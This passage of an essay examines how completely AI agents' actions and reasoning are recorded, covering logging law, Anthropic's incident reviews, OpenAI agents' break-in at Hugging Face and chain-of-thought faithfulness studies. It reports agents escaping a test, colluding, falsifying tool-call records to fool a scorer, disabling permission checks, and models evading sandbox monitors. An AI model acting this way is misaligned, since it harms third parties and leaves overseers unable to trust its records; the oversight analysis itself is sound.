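The first section assumed that whoever runs the harness can store everything the model returns, $y_t$, at every step. With these defenses, the shop can still store everything it receives, but it receives an edited version of $y_t$. Only the provider has the original, for as long as the provider keeps it. Karvonen and colleagues describe checking output token by token against the weights, but an auditor can't do this with a paraphrase, because the model didn't write those tokens. Paraphrasing doesn't affect tool calls in the same way, since the harness needs their exact text to run them. The shop can therefore still prove that its agent asked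 to refund $80, but it has weaker evidence of the agent's stated reasons.

### Models that run on private machines

Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights of a model such as Kimi K2 and run it themselves. No provider is then involved to keep a 30-day log or run automated checks on inputs and outputs. By contrast, requests from zero-retention customers still pass through the provider's live safety classifiers.

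The harness may well save a transcript on the owner's disk, because programmers want to resume interrupted sessions. But the owner can turn this off or delete the file, and nobody else has a copy. Any remaining traces are with the websites and services the agent contacted. A shop's server could show that someone at a certain internet address filled in a refund form at 3 a.m., but not the prompt that led to it, or even that an AI agent did it. If the agent worked only on local files, there may be no outside trace.

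An agent on a private machine can be recorded as fully as any other, and in some ways more fully, because its owner has the weights and could also save the activations. But the owner alone decides whether to keep a record, and may have the most reason not to.

### Laws that require logs and laws that limit them

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duties. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires a system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the company that uses the system. The provider is whoever puts the finished system on the market, which is often not the company that trained the model inside it.

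These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

They will also cover less than a complete record. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the lamp shop wouldn't have to log anything under these articles. For high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly describes the purposes logs should serve, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the system operates. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use. A hiring agent could plausibly comply without anyone storing its full context at every step. An employer also can't rely on the model provider's abuse logs to meet the six-month duty, because those are kept for only 30 days.

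By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018, allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. People can also ask a company to erase their data. A complete transcript of the lamp refund includes the customer's name, address and order history, and perhaps a photograph of their living room. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the shop has to be able to justify the one it chooses.

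The GDPR and the AI Act conflict less than they first appear to. A company can refuse to erase data that another law obliges it to keep, or that it needs for a legal claim, and the AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Cases where no law requires the log are harder. Of the two laws, only the GDPR then applies, and the possibility of a future investigation is a weak justification for keeping everyone's complaints indefinitely. Shi and DiFranzo make the related point that developers can end up seeing employees' work and private records they don't need. They suggest keeping one common record of each action and showing each reader only the part that person needs. An auditor might see the approval and the amount, and the customer might see the decision and how to challenge it.

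A court can override a company's retention policy. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. *The New York Times* and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted the output as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people uninvolved in the lawsuit. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

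A court order required the company to keep chats that users deleted in June 2025, which those users would reasonably have expected to be gone by July. The order didn't cover business customers with Zero Data Retention, and it would have preserved little if it had, because a court can't recover text that the company never stored.

### What laboratories record of their own agents

An AI company that tests its own model is the provider, the deploying company and the user at once. It has the model's original reasoning and weights, and no customer contract requires it to delete anything. Such a company should have the most complete records, and Anthropic's investigations in 2026 suggest that its records are largely complete.

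Anthropic began going through its stored transcripts on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic started by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

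Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported less serious cases. The transcript review also found these, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The models had exploited software flaws, submitted forms they shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on public data. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic discovered these cases in late September and notified the agencies involved.

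While doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted the tip on July 18 and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28. The police and Anthropic each had a record of the tip, but neither record was much use until someone connected the two. The police had all along had the form, which had blank name and contact fields and which their system had marked as spam. Anthropic had the transcript, from which it concluded that the model was probably making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

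The other delays were longer. The January incident took about seven months to come to light. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar, which had questioned Anthropic, complains that an April incident went unnoticed for roughly three months and that nothing suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught it. In a post quoted by Defense One (2026), Anthropic conceded that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

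Reading records late is a different failure from not having them, and keeping them longer partly makes up for it. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the January, April and Philadelphia transcripts would have been gone before anyone read them. Businesses that rely on their model provider's default retention period should worry about this, since there's little reason to think an ordinary company would notice a misbehaving agent faster than Anthropic did.

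The stored text also let Anthropic's researchers restart models from chosen points in the transcripts, with some of the evidence changed, to see whether the models would still attack. It also let them analyze the models' activations. A customer with only a paraphrased log could not do either of these things.

### Where the laboratories' records have gaps

Automated monitors check much less than Anthropic stores. According to rud.is, one monitor checked all the extended reasoning from Anthropic's common agent harnesses, but without the prompts. Another, with access to the prompts, checked 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding harnesses and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in this other traffic. The percentages measure how much the monitor checked, not how much activity Anthropic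 stored.

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who see only the published coverage figures should probably treat them as optimistic.

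From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors who rate the models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so for eleven months Anthropic had no list of suspicious exchanges and no sign that one was missing. It could repair much of the damage because it had kept transcripts, and anyone with the text can produce the flags again. A newer model run over the transcripts flagged 62 that weren't deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse.

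Another case in the same risk report had no such backup. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and these weren't monitored either. People found out when one of them deleted many jobs on the cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

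## How complete the records were in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those joined the break-in. Outside investigators later estimated how much of this activity OpenAI's records contained, which gives a numerical check on the claim that an operator can record everything an agent does.

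*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three investigators found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were staff members of METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Checking one record against another

Their main source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, the original reasoning that OpenAI's customers see only in summary. They also had a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised in a shared storage system. Most of its 1.2 million entries were pieces of files that the agents had split up to send, but about 63,000 were ordinary messages.

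The board was a second record, like the payment company's list of transactions in the lamp refund. If an agent's transcript was missing, the agent's messages would still be on the board.

They randomly sampled 100 messages sent between July 7 and July 13, excluding the file fragments. For each one, they had an AI agent search every transcript for where the message was written.

| Result of the search | Messages |
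|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that sent the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The search found the responsible agent for 99% of the messages and the exact action for 93%. Wijk and colleagues are a little more cautious. They believe the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

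A sample of 100 is fairly small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide: about 95% to almost 100% for the agents and 86% to 97% for the actions. "Well over 95%" is a reasonable best guess, but the sample alone can't quite establish it. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' computers reset, suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the sample.

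Both percentages measure only activity on the board. OpenAI had collected most of the transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from them. No message on the board would show that it was missing. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, for example by swapping files through outside services. The investigators think this was a small minority of the communication, partly because they could look for it in the transcripts.

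### The first set of transcripts was much less complete

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a similar test, they found that 15 of the messages they sampled were about the attack on Hugging Face, but they could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

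OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. This time it included every transcript from the relevant tests and dates that matched a simple search for the board.

The missing transcripts had existed all along, but an outsider can see retained records only if somebody finds the relevant ones and hands them over. The first set would have been easy to mistake for a full account, since a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens. The board exposed the problem, and most investigations of AI agents won't have one.

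Storing all 1,300 transcripts, at five million tokens each, would cost about 50 cents a month at the price assumed earlier. Analyzing them used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

The public has seen less of the raw reasoning than the investigators did. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of it. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 quoted passages, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

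### Lost activity and missing times

Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and some broke off early. In one case, a message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after the transcript it seemed to belong to had ended, although a program the agent had left running may have sent it.

Other gaps came from resets, which returned an agent's computer to an earlier state. A reset erased recent activity from the transcript and from the agent's memory, but not from the board. One agent found messages there that it had written, and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. An agent's context is both its memory and the record of what it did, so a single fault can destroy both, whereas a person whose computer lost an hour of work would still remember that hour and could describe it to an investigator.

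The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, only an approximate start and end for each run. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the times within the time and computing power available. They estimated them instead from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. Suppose an agent saw the time $t_a$ at step $a$ and $t_b$ at step $b$. The estimate for a step $k$ in between is

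$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

If the agent saw 14:00 at step 10 and 14:10 at step 30, the estimated time for step 20 is 14:05. This treats every step as equally long, so the estimate will be wrong if the agent spent eight of those ten minutes waiting for one program to finish.

To check the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbors. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse.

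OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. Ten were moments when the agent had seen the time, and for these the estimated times were right to within seconds. For the ten in between, they were right to within a few minutes. OpenAI had presumably stored many more exact times, then, in a form that was hard to match with the transcripts. An error of a few minutes makes little difference to an account of a five-day incident, but it matters more for working out which of two agents had an idea first, when hundreds of them were reading the same board.

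The investigators couldn't question the model that powered about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, encrypted it and cut off research access. They therefore couldn't restart it from chosen points in the transcripts, as Anthropic's researchers did with their own models.

### Falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. In those places, the transcript doesn't reliably show what the agent did.

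All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognize. The true number is probably higher, because their automated search missed several cases they knew about from other evidence. Very good falsifications might also have gone undetected, but the researchers consider this unlikely because they would then expect to find some middling attempts too, and they found none.

These transcripts could still be accurate records of the text that entered and left the model. The agents saw no output that wasn't in their transcripts. But because of the falsification, that text didn't show what actually ran on the computer. Tamper-evident logging wouldn't have fixed this by itself, because the entries were already false when they were written.

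The agents were exposed mostly by the rest of the transcript, which showed their preparations and the plans they discussed openly in their reasoning. A human bookkeeper who falsifies an invoice doesn't normally leave a written explanation of how and why. The investigators also searched for agents that had manipulated their own chain of thought to fool a grader and found no evidence of it.

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the aim was to trick an automated scorer that the agents believed would read the transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, but this behavior suggests that agents may be more likely to falsify a record when they expect it to be checked.

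OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, is more favorable. It acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors ultimately see. However, the investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

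The two statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to rewrite earlier entries. Neither report settles this, and the investigators published theirs without having seen OpenAI's. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the agents used better integrity primitives*, calls OpenAI's statement proven false. That claim is too strong, since it isn't clear which logs the monitors read. But the investigators' evidence is more specific, and someone who read only OpenAI's report would trust the transcripts too much.

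There is less disagreement about whether older entries were changed. Many agents tried to edit or delete logs of what they had already done, but the copies they could reach weren't the ones OpenAI kept. The investigators found no successful attempt up to July 13, the end of the period they studied.

The investigators are a little less sure about the board. Agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it by July 19, and OpenAI didn't copy its contents until July 20. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board in a way that mattered, since the agents had little reason to, but they can't rule it out.

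### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company analyzed with the help of AI. It didn't yet know who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The two companies linked the breach to OpenAI's agents by comparing what each had found. On July 20, OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI already had the transcripts of the break-in on July 17, when it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its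 data.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its count of about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, over roughly four and a half days. The company reconstructed the actions from its own platform's logs and from logs the agents had left on an outside computer they were using. The count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so it doesn't show how many are missing.

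The two sides differed most clearly in what they could learn about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The transcripts show that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for around 60% of them, and to find solutions or other agents' attempts for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail and noted that the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face's inference was sensible and partly right, but the company couldn't have corrected it from its logs alone.

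Hugging Face also could not easily tell how many intruders there were. In its first disclosure, it blamed "an autonomous AI agent", but the transcripts indicate that there were about 700 separate agents.

### The same break-in by people

After a human intrusion, investigators are usually in Hugging Face's position, with the victim's logs and perhaps some files that the intruders left on other machines. They may get the intruders' messages if the police seize a computer or a group member leaks them. They seldom get a record of what the intruders were thinking, so they have to infer it from conduct or rely on what a suspect later chooses to tell them.

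The investigators had most of the group's messages, and for most of those they could also read the sender's reasoning at the time. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorized only the target server, "not HF infra". Prosecutors would rarely find a written acknowledgment from a human hacker, made during the break-in, that it was unauthorized. Even with the gaps and falsified entries, the record of the intruders' side was far more complete than a human group would normally leave.

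But all of it came from OpenAI, which had kept the transcripts and decided to share them. If the agents had run on a private machine whose owner deleted the transcripts, Hugging Face would have had only the evidence it had on July 16. That evidence was enough to describe the attack and report it to law enforcement, but not to name a suspect.

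## Recorded reasoning and unrecorded thought

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could work out why the agents did it because the agents had written out their reasoning as they worked. Such text is a record of deliberation only if it matches what caused the model to act. Suppose the lamp shop's agent writes "Section 4 covers breakage in transit" and then pays. The log would be the same whether the model paid because of the policy, or paid because the customer sounded angry and cited the policy because replies about refunds usually do.

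A model's reasoning can leave two kinds of record, the chain of thought and the activations. Anyone can read the chain of thought, but it may omit or misstate what produced the answer. The activations are the computation itself, and anyone with the weights can recompute them from the recorded text, but researchers can interpret only part of them. Human thinking only occasionally leaves a record like the chain of thought, and it leaves none like the activations.

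### Whether the text names what changed the answer

Researchers test this by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a user who is usually right believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and an accurate account of the reasoning should include the hint.

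Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with downloadable weights. The questions were 300 from a broad exam covering 57 subjects and 198 on graduate-level science, and there were six kinds of hint. Some invited the model to agree with the user, for example, and others hid the answer in metadata. With one run per question without a hint and one for each kind of hint, that makes

$$12 \times 498 \times (1 + 6) = 41{,}832 \text{ runs}.$$

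The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. In these runs, models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Across all models, acknowledgment was lowest for hints that played on consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited agreement with the user (53.9%).

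These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Deciding whether a passage "acknowledges" a hint takes judgment, and when Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the hints about agreeing with the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Some models may also have switched answers at random, since a hosted model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. In those cases, the hint would not have caused the switch, so the model would have had no influence to acknowledge.

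Young's keyword counts matter more for record-keeping. Acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, although a short answer to an exam question leaves out most things anyway. Either way, a company that logs only final answers would lose most of these mentions, and a company that receives a summary of the reasoning can't be sure that the summary includes them.

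*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found a much lower rate across 11 leading models, which mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 ordinary trials. Among the models with several hundred trials each, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these rates include trials in which the model ignored the hint, and in those trials not mentioning it concealed no influence on the answer. When the models were told that their reasoning was "being monitored and logged", the rate was 21.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

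Mehta then asked each model whether it had noticed any hints, suggested answers or metadata, and the models answered yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. Mehta takes this to mean that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. That seems too strong, because the follow-up question tells the model what to look for while the original question is still in its context, so it may have found the hint only on a second reading. In a separate test, Mehta instructed models to report hints in questions that contained none, and they reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials. Questioning a model afterwards is therefore a poor replacement for reasoning text that was not kept.

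The recorded reasoning is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, found that monitors that read the chain of thought catch more misbehavior than monitors that see only actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically more revealing. This fits with the hint experiments, because a model can use a hint in a single step, without working anything out, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face had to plan for days.

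### Why hard problems leave text

A model processes each token through its layers in a fixed order. It can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps one after another before it has to produce a token. Once it has written that token, the token becomes part of the input, and another pass through the layers can build on it. If the model has $L$ layers and writes $n$ tokens, the longest possible chain of steps that depend on each other is roughly

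$$D = L \times n.$$

A model with 100 layers can perform 100 sequential steps of computation for each token. If a problem needs 1,000 such steps, the model has to write at least ten tokens to reach the answer. It might write something that people can't decipher, and Young cites earlier work showing that models can encode reasoning in innocent-looking text. But models learned to write from people, and so far their written reasoning has mostly been readable.

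Models have quickly become able to do more without writing anything. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical version, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated when it warned of the problem in May.

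According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI had models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. The jump is large, though the exact ratio doesn't mean much because the times are estimates of difficulty.

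OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. It uses two indirect measures: how well a model performs with no chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. The first improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training on huge amounts of writing:

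$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives each actual next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Developers train bigger models largely to lower this number. So the loss of visible reasoning seems to come with ordinary progress, and a developer can't avoid it by leaving out an optional feature. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same correlation and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures.

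Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. A looped transformer, for example, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. With $R$ passes, the limit above becomes $L \times R \times n$. Ten passes would let the 100-layer model take 1,000 steps before writing its first token.

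The second measure, how well models can control their reasoning text, has also risen. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' poor control as a safety advantage. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when OpenAI told models to alter their reasoning text, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase this control.

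These tests measure what models can do when instructed. AISI's comparable test also told models what to leave out, and its report has no data on how often they do this unprompted. The recent models still found it hard to sustain when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI itself calls both measures imperfect proxies for whether anyone could catch a misbehaving model.

### A complete log with less in it

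Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. Even if the harness stored all the text from such a run, the record would contain no reasoning, because the model returned none.

The same could happen at the lamp shop. Suppose its agent handles 1,000 refunds a year and writes down a reason for 900 of them this year and 300 next year, after the shop switches to a newer model. The log contains all of the model's text in both years, but the share of refunds with a stated reason falls from 90% to 30%. A dashboard that reported only how much of the text was logged would show no change. For the 700 refunds without a stated reason next year, the shop's manager would have to infer the reason from the action, much as with a clerk who kept no notes.

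AISI has some evidence on how much actions reveal by themselves. It had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, according to 凤凰网, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Still, in many runs the record of actions contained all the evidence, but the monitor couldn't tell from it what the model was doing.

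Models may also write less because they expect a reader. OpenAI found that its agents' reasoning text became noticeably shorter when it told them that a monitor was watching. A similar notice changed nothing in Mehta's study, possibly because Mehta counted mentions of hints in exam questions and tested models from a year earlier.

### What the activations add

A clerk's passing thought is lost if it goes unrecorded. When an AI agent reasons without writing text, an operator with the model's weights can still recompute the activations, but they are hard to interpret.

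A common tool is a probe, a small formula that researchers fit to examples. To find out whether the refund model registers anger, they would collect the activations $h$ from emails they had labeled angry or calm, and look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

comes out high for the angry emails and low for the calm ones. They could then apply the probe to the moment when the model approved the lamp refund. A high score would suggest that the model had registered the customer's anger, even if it never mentioned it. Young points to research with probes that suggests this can work, because activations may contain information about whether an answer is correct that is missing from the reasoning text.

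A high score wouldn't show that the anger caused the refund, though. A clerk can notice that a customer is furious and still decide strictly by policy. To test whether anger affected the decision, researchers would have to weaken the anger signal inside the model, run the decision again many times and see whether approvals became rarer. If the real cause was something nobody had considered, such as a similarity between the order number and one in an earlier example, researchers wouldn't have built a probe to detect it.

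For now, the activations supplement the text but don't replace it. OpenAI, whose newest model, Astra, relies least on the text, was still investigating activation monitoring as an alternative when it released the model. But the record doesn't degrade while researchers learn to read it, so an operator who keeps the tokens and weights from 2026 can still analyze them in 2036 with the methods available then.

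### What stands in for a record of human thought

A clerk's thinking is recorded only where somebody chose to put it into words. If she types "covered, sec. 4" next to the order, the shop has her conclusion. A draft of her reply might show that she first meant to refuse. Minutes of a meeting about the refund policy would list what the staff decided and perhaps the main reasons, but leave out most of what they said and every thought they left unsaid. People write all of these knowing that somebody may read them.

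A manager can ask a worker later why she did something, but the answer depends on her memory and candor, and on whether she knew her reasons to begin with.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often don't know why they made a choice. In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey in a store, 52 passersby looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favored those further to the right and chose the pair at the far right almost four times as often as the pair at the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

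Nisbett and Wilson concluded from many such cases that people explain their choices by applying commonsense theories of why anyone would make them, rather than by observing the cause in their own minds. A stranger who had only heard the situation described would often give the same explanation. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the clerk will say that she approved the refund because of the policy, whether or not that was her reason, since it is the commonsense explanation for a clerk's approval.

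The best-known reply came from K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They accepted that people are bad at explaining causes after the fact, but argued that this is little evidence about whether they can report what they are thinking at the time. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head can accurately report "36 times 4 is 144, 36 times 20 is 720, so 864", because they have to hold each number in attention to use it. On this view, the shoppers failed because they were asked about something they had never attended to. No shopper could have observed the effect of position anyway, since each saw only one arrangement and the effect appears only when researchers combine the choices of many people.

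Later evidence mostly supports Ericsson and Simon on thinking aloud. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that people who said their thoughts aloud did about as well on their tasks as people who worked silently, though they tended to take longer. Thinking aloud can therefore record thought while leaving it fairly undisturbed. People who were asked to explain their thinking did better than the silent group, which suggests that the request changed how they thought and so partly created what was recorded.

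Even a good think-aloud record is incomplete. When the clerk recognizes a regular customer's name, she does so without any intermediate steps she could report. Experts do much of their work this way. Hardly anyone thinks aloud for a whole working day, either.

### How the two kinds of report compare

The hint experiments use much the same design as the stocking experiment. In both, researchers introduce a cause, measure its effect on the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In Young's test, models acknowledged the hints at rates of roughly 40% to 90%, while none of the shoppers mentioned position. The comparison is unfair to the shoppers, because a model can quote a written hint but a shopper has no reason to think about where an item sits on a table. The gap might well narrow if people were tested with written hints, or models with the order of the answer options.

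The timing of the reports is a more reliable difference. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more like thinking aloud than like a shopper's explanation. But people in the think-aloud studies solved the problems about as well in silence, whereas a model must write something to solve a problem with too many steps for its layers. In those cases, the text is part of how the model reaches the answer. This is the best reason to trust a chain of thought, and the 40-minute mathematics problems are worrying because they reduce the range of tasks it applies to.

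On easy decisions, an AI agent's written reasoning is probably more like a human clerk's note than the word "transcript" suggests. A modern model needs few steps to decide whether to refund $80 for a broken lamp. Like the clerk's note, the reasoning it writes may be a plausible justification that could be accurate, though the task doesn't require it to be.

### How much a person takes in

A record of reasoning is easier to interpret alongside a record of the information the reasoner had. For an AI agent, that information is the context. No such record exists for a person, and it would be very long. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the Caltech researchers Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A fast typist, by comparison, produces about 10 bits per second,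 because 120 words a minute is about ten characters a second and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister find rates of the same order for many other activities, including competitive video games and feats of memory.

Over an eight-hour shift, or 28,800 seconds, these rates give

$$10 \times 28{,}800 = 288{,}000 \text{ bits} = 36 \text{ kB}$$

for behavior, and

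$$10^9 \times 28{,}800 = 2.88 \times 10^{13} \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ TB}$$

for sensory input. A shift's worth of deliberate behavior would fit in a short text file, at least in principle. The input is a hundred million times larger.

A person's sensory inputs are small enough to store. The 3.6 TB is close to the 3.2 TB of activations from the 200-call run described earlier, and storing it would cost about $72 a month at the same price. A recorder wouldn't need all of it. The billion bits measure what the sense organs can pick up, most of it in the eyes and most of it redundant. An ordinary camera and microphone could capture much of what the clerk saw and heard with far less data.

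Such a recording would still not show which ten bits she used. The camera might capture a policy poster on the wall behind her screen without revealing whether she read it. Zheng and Meister estimate how fast information gets through, which doesn't help an investigator find which of the billion bits it came from. The recording also leaves out her memory. A complaint she handled last month may have decided the case, and no recording of today's shift would contain it. An earlier complaint can affect an agent's decision only if the harness put it into the context or training left some trace of it in the weights, and someone could have stored both the context and the weights.

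A complete log of an agent's context has a milder version of the same problem. If the context held 6,000 tokens, the log shows that the shipping clause was among them, but not whether it affected the decision. An investigator can test for an effect by deleting the clause and rerunning the decision a few dozen times, but can't run the same test on the clerk, who can't be made to forget the poster.

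### The white-box dispute

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope called AI a "white box" in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Engineers can easily read and change any number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that access to the numbers is different from understanding them. Byrnes wrote that a satisfying explanation of why a model reliably answers "apple" and not "banana" might take "decades of work". Kaj Sotala, in a comment under the post, thought that researchers would have fairly rigorous tools for such questions in less than a decade.

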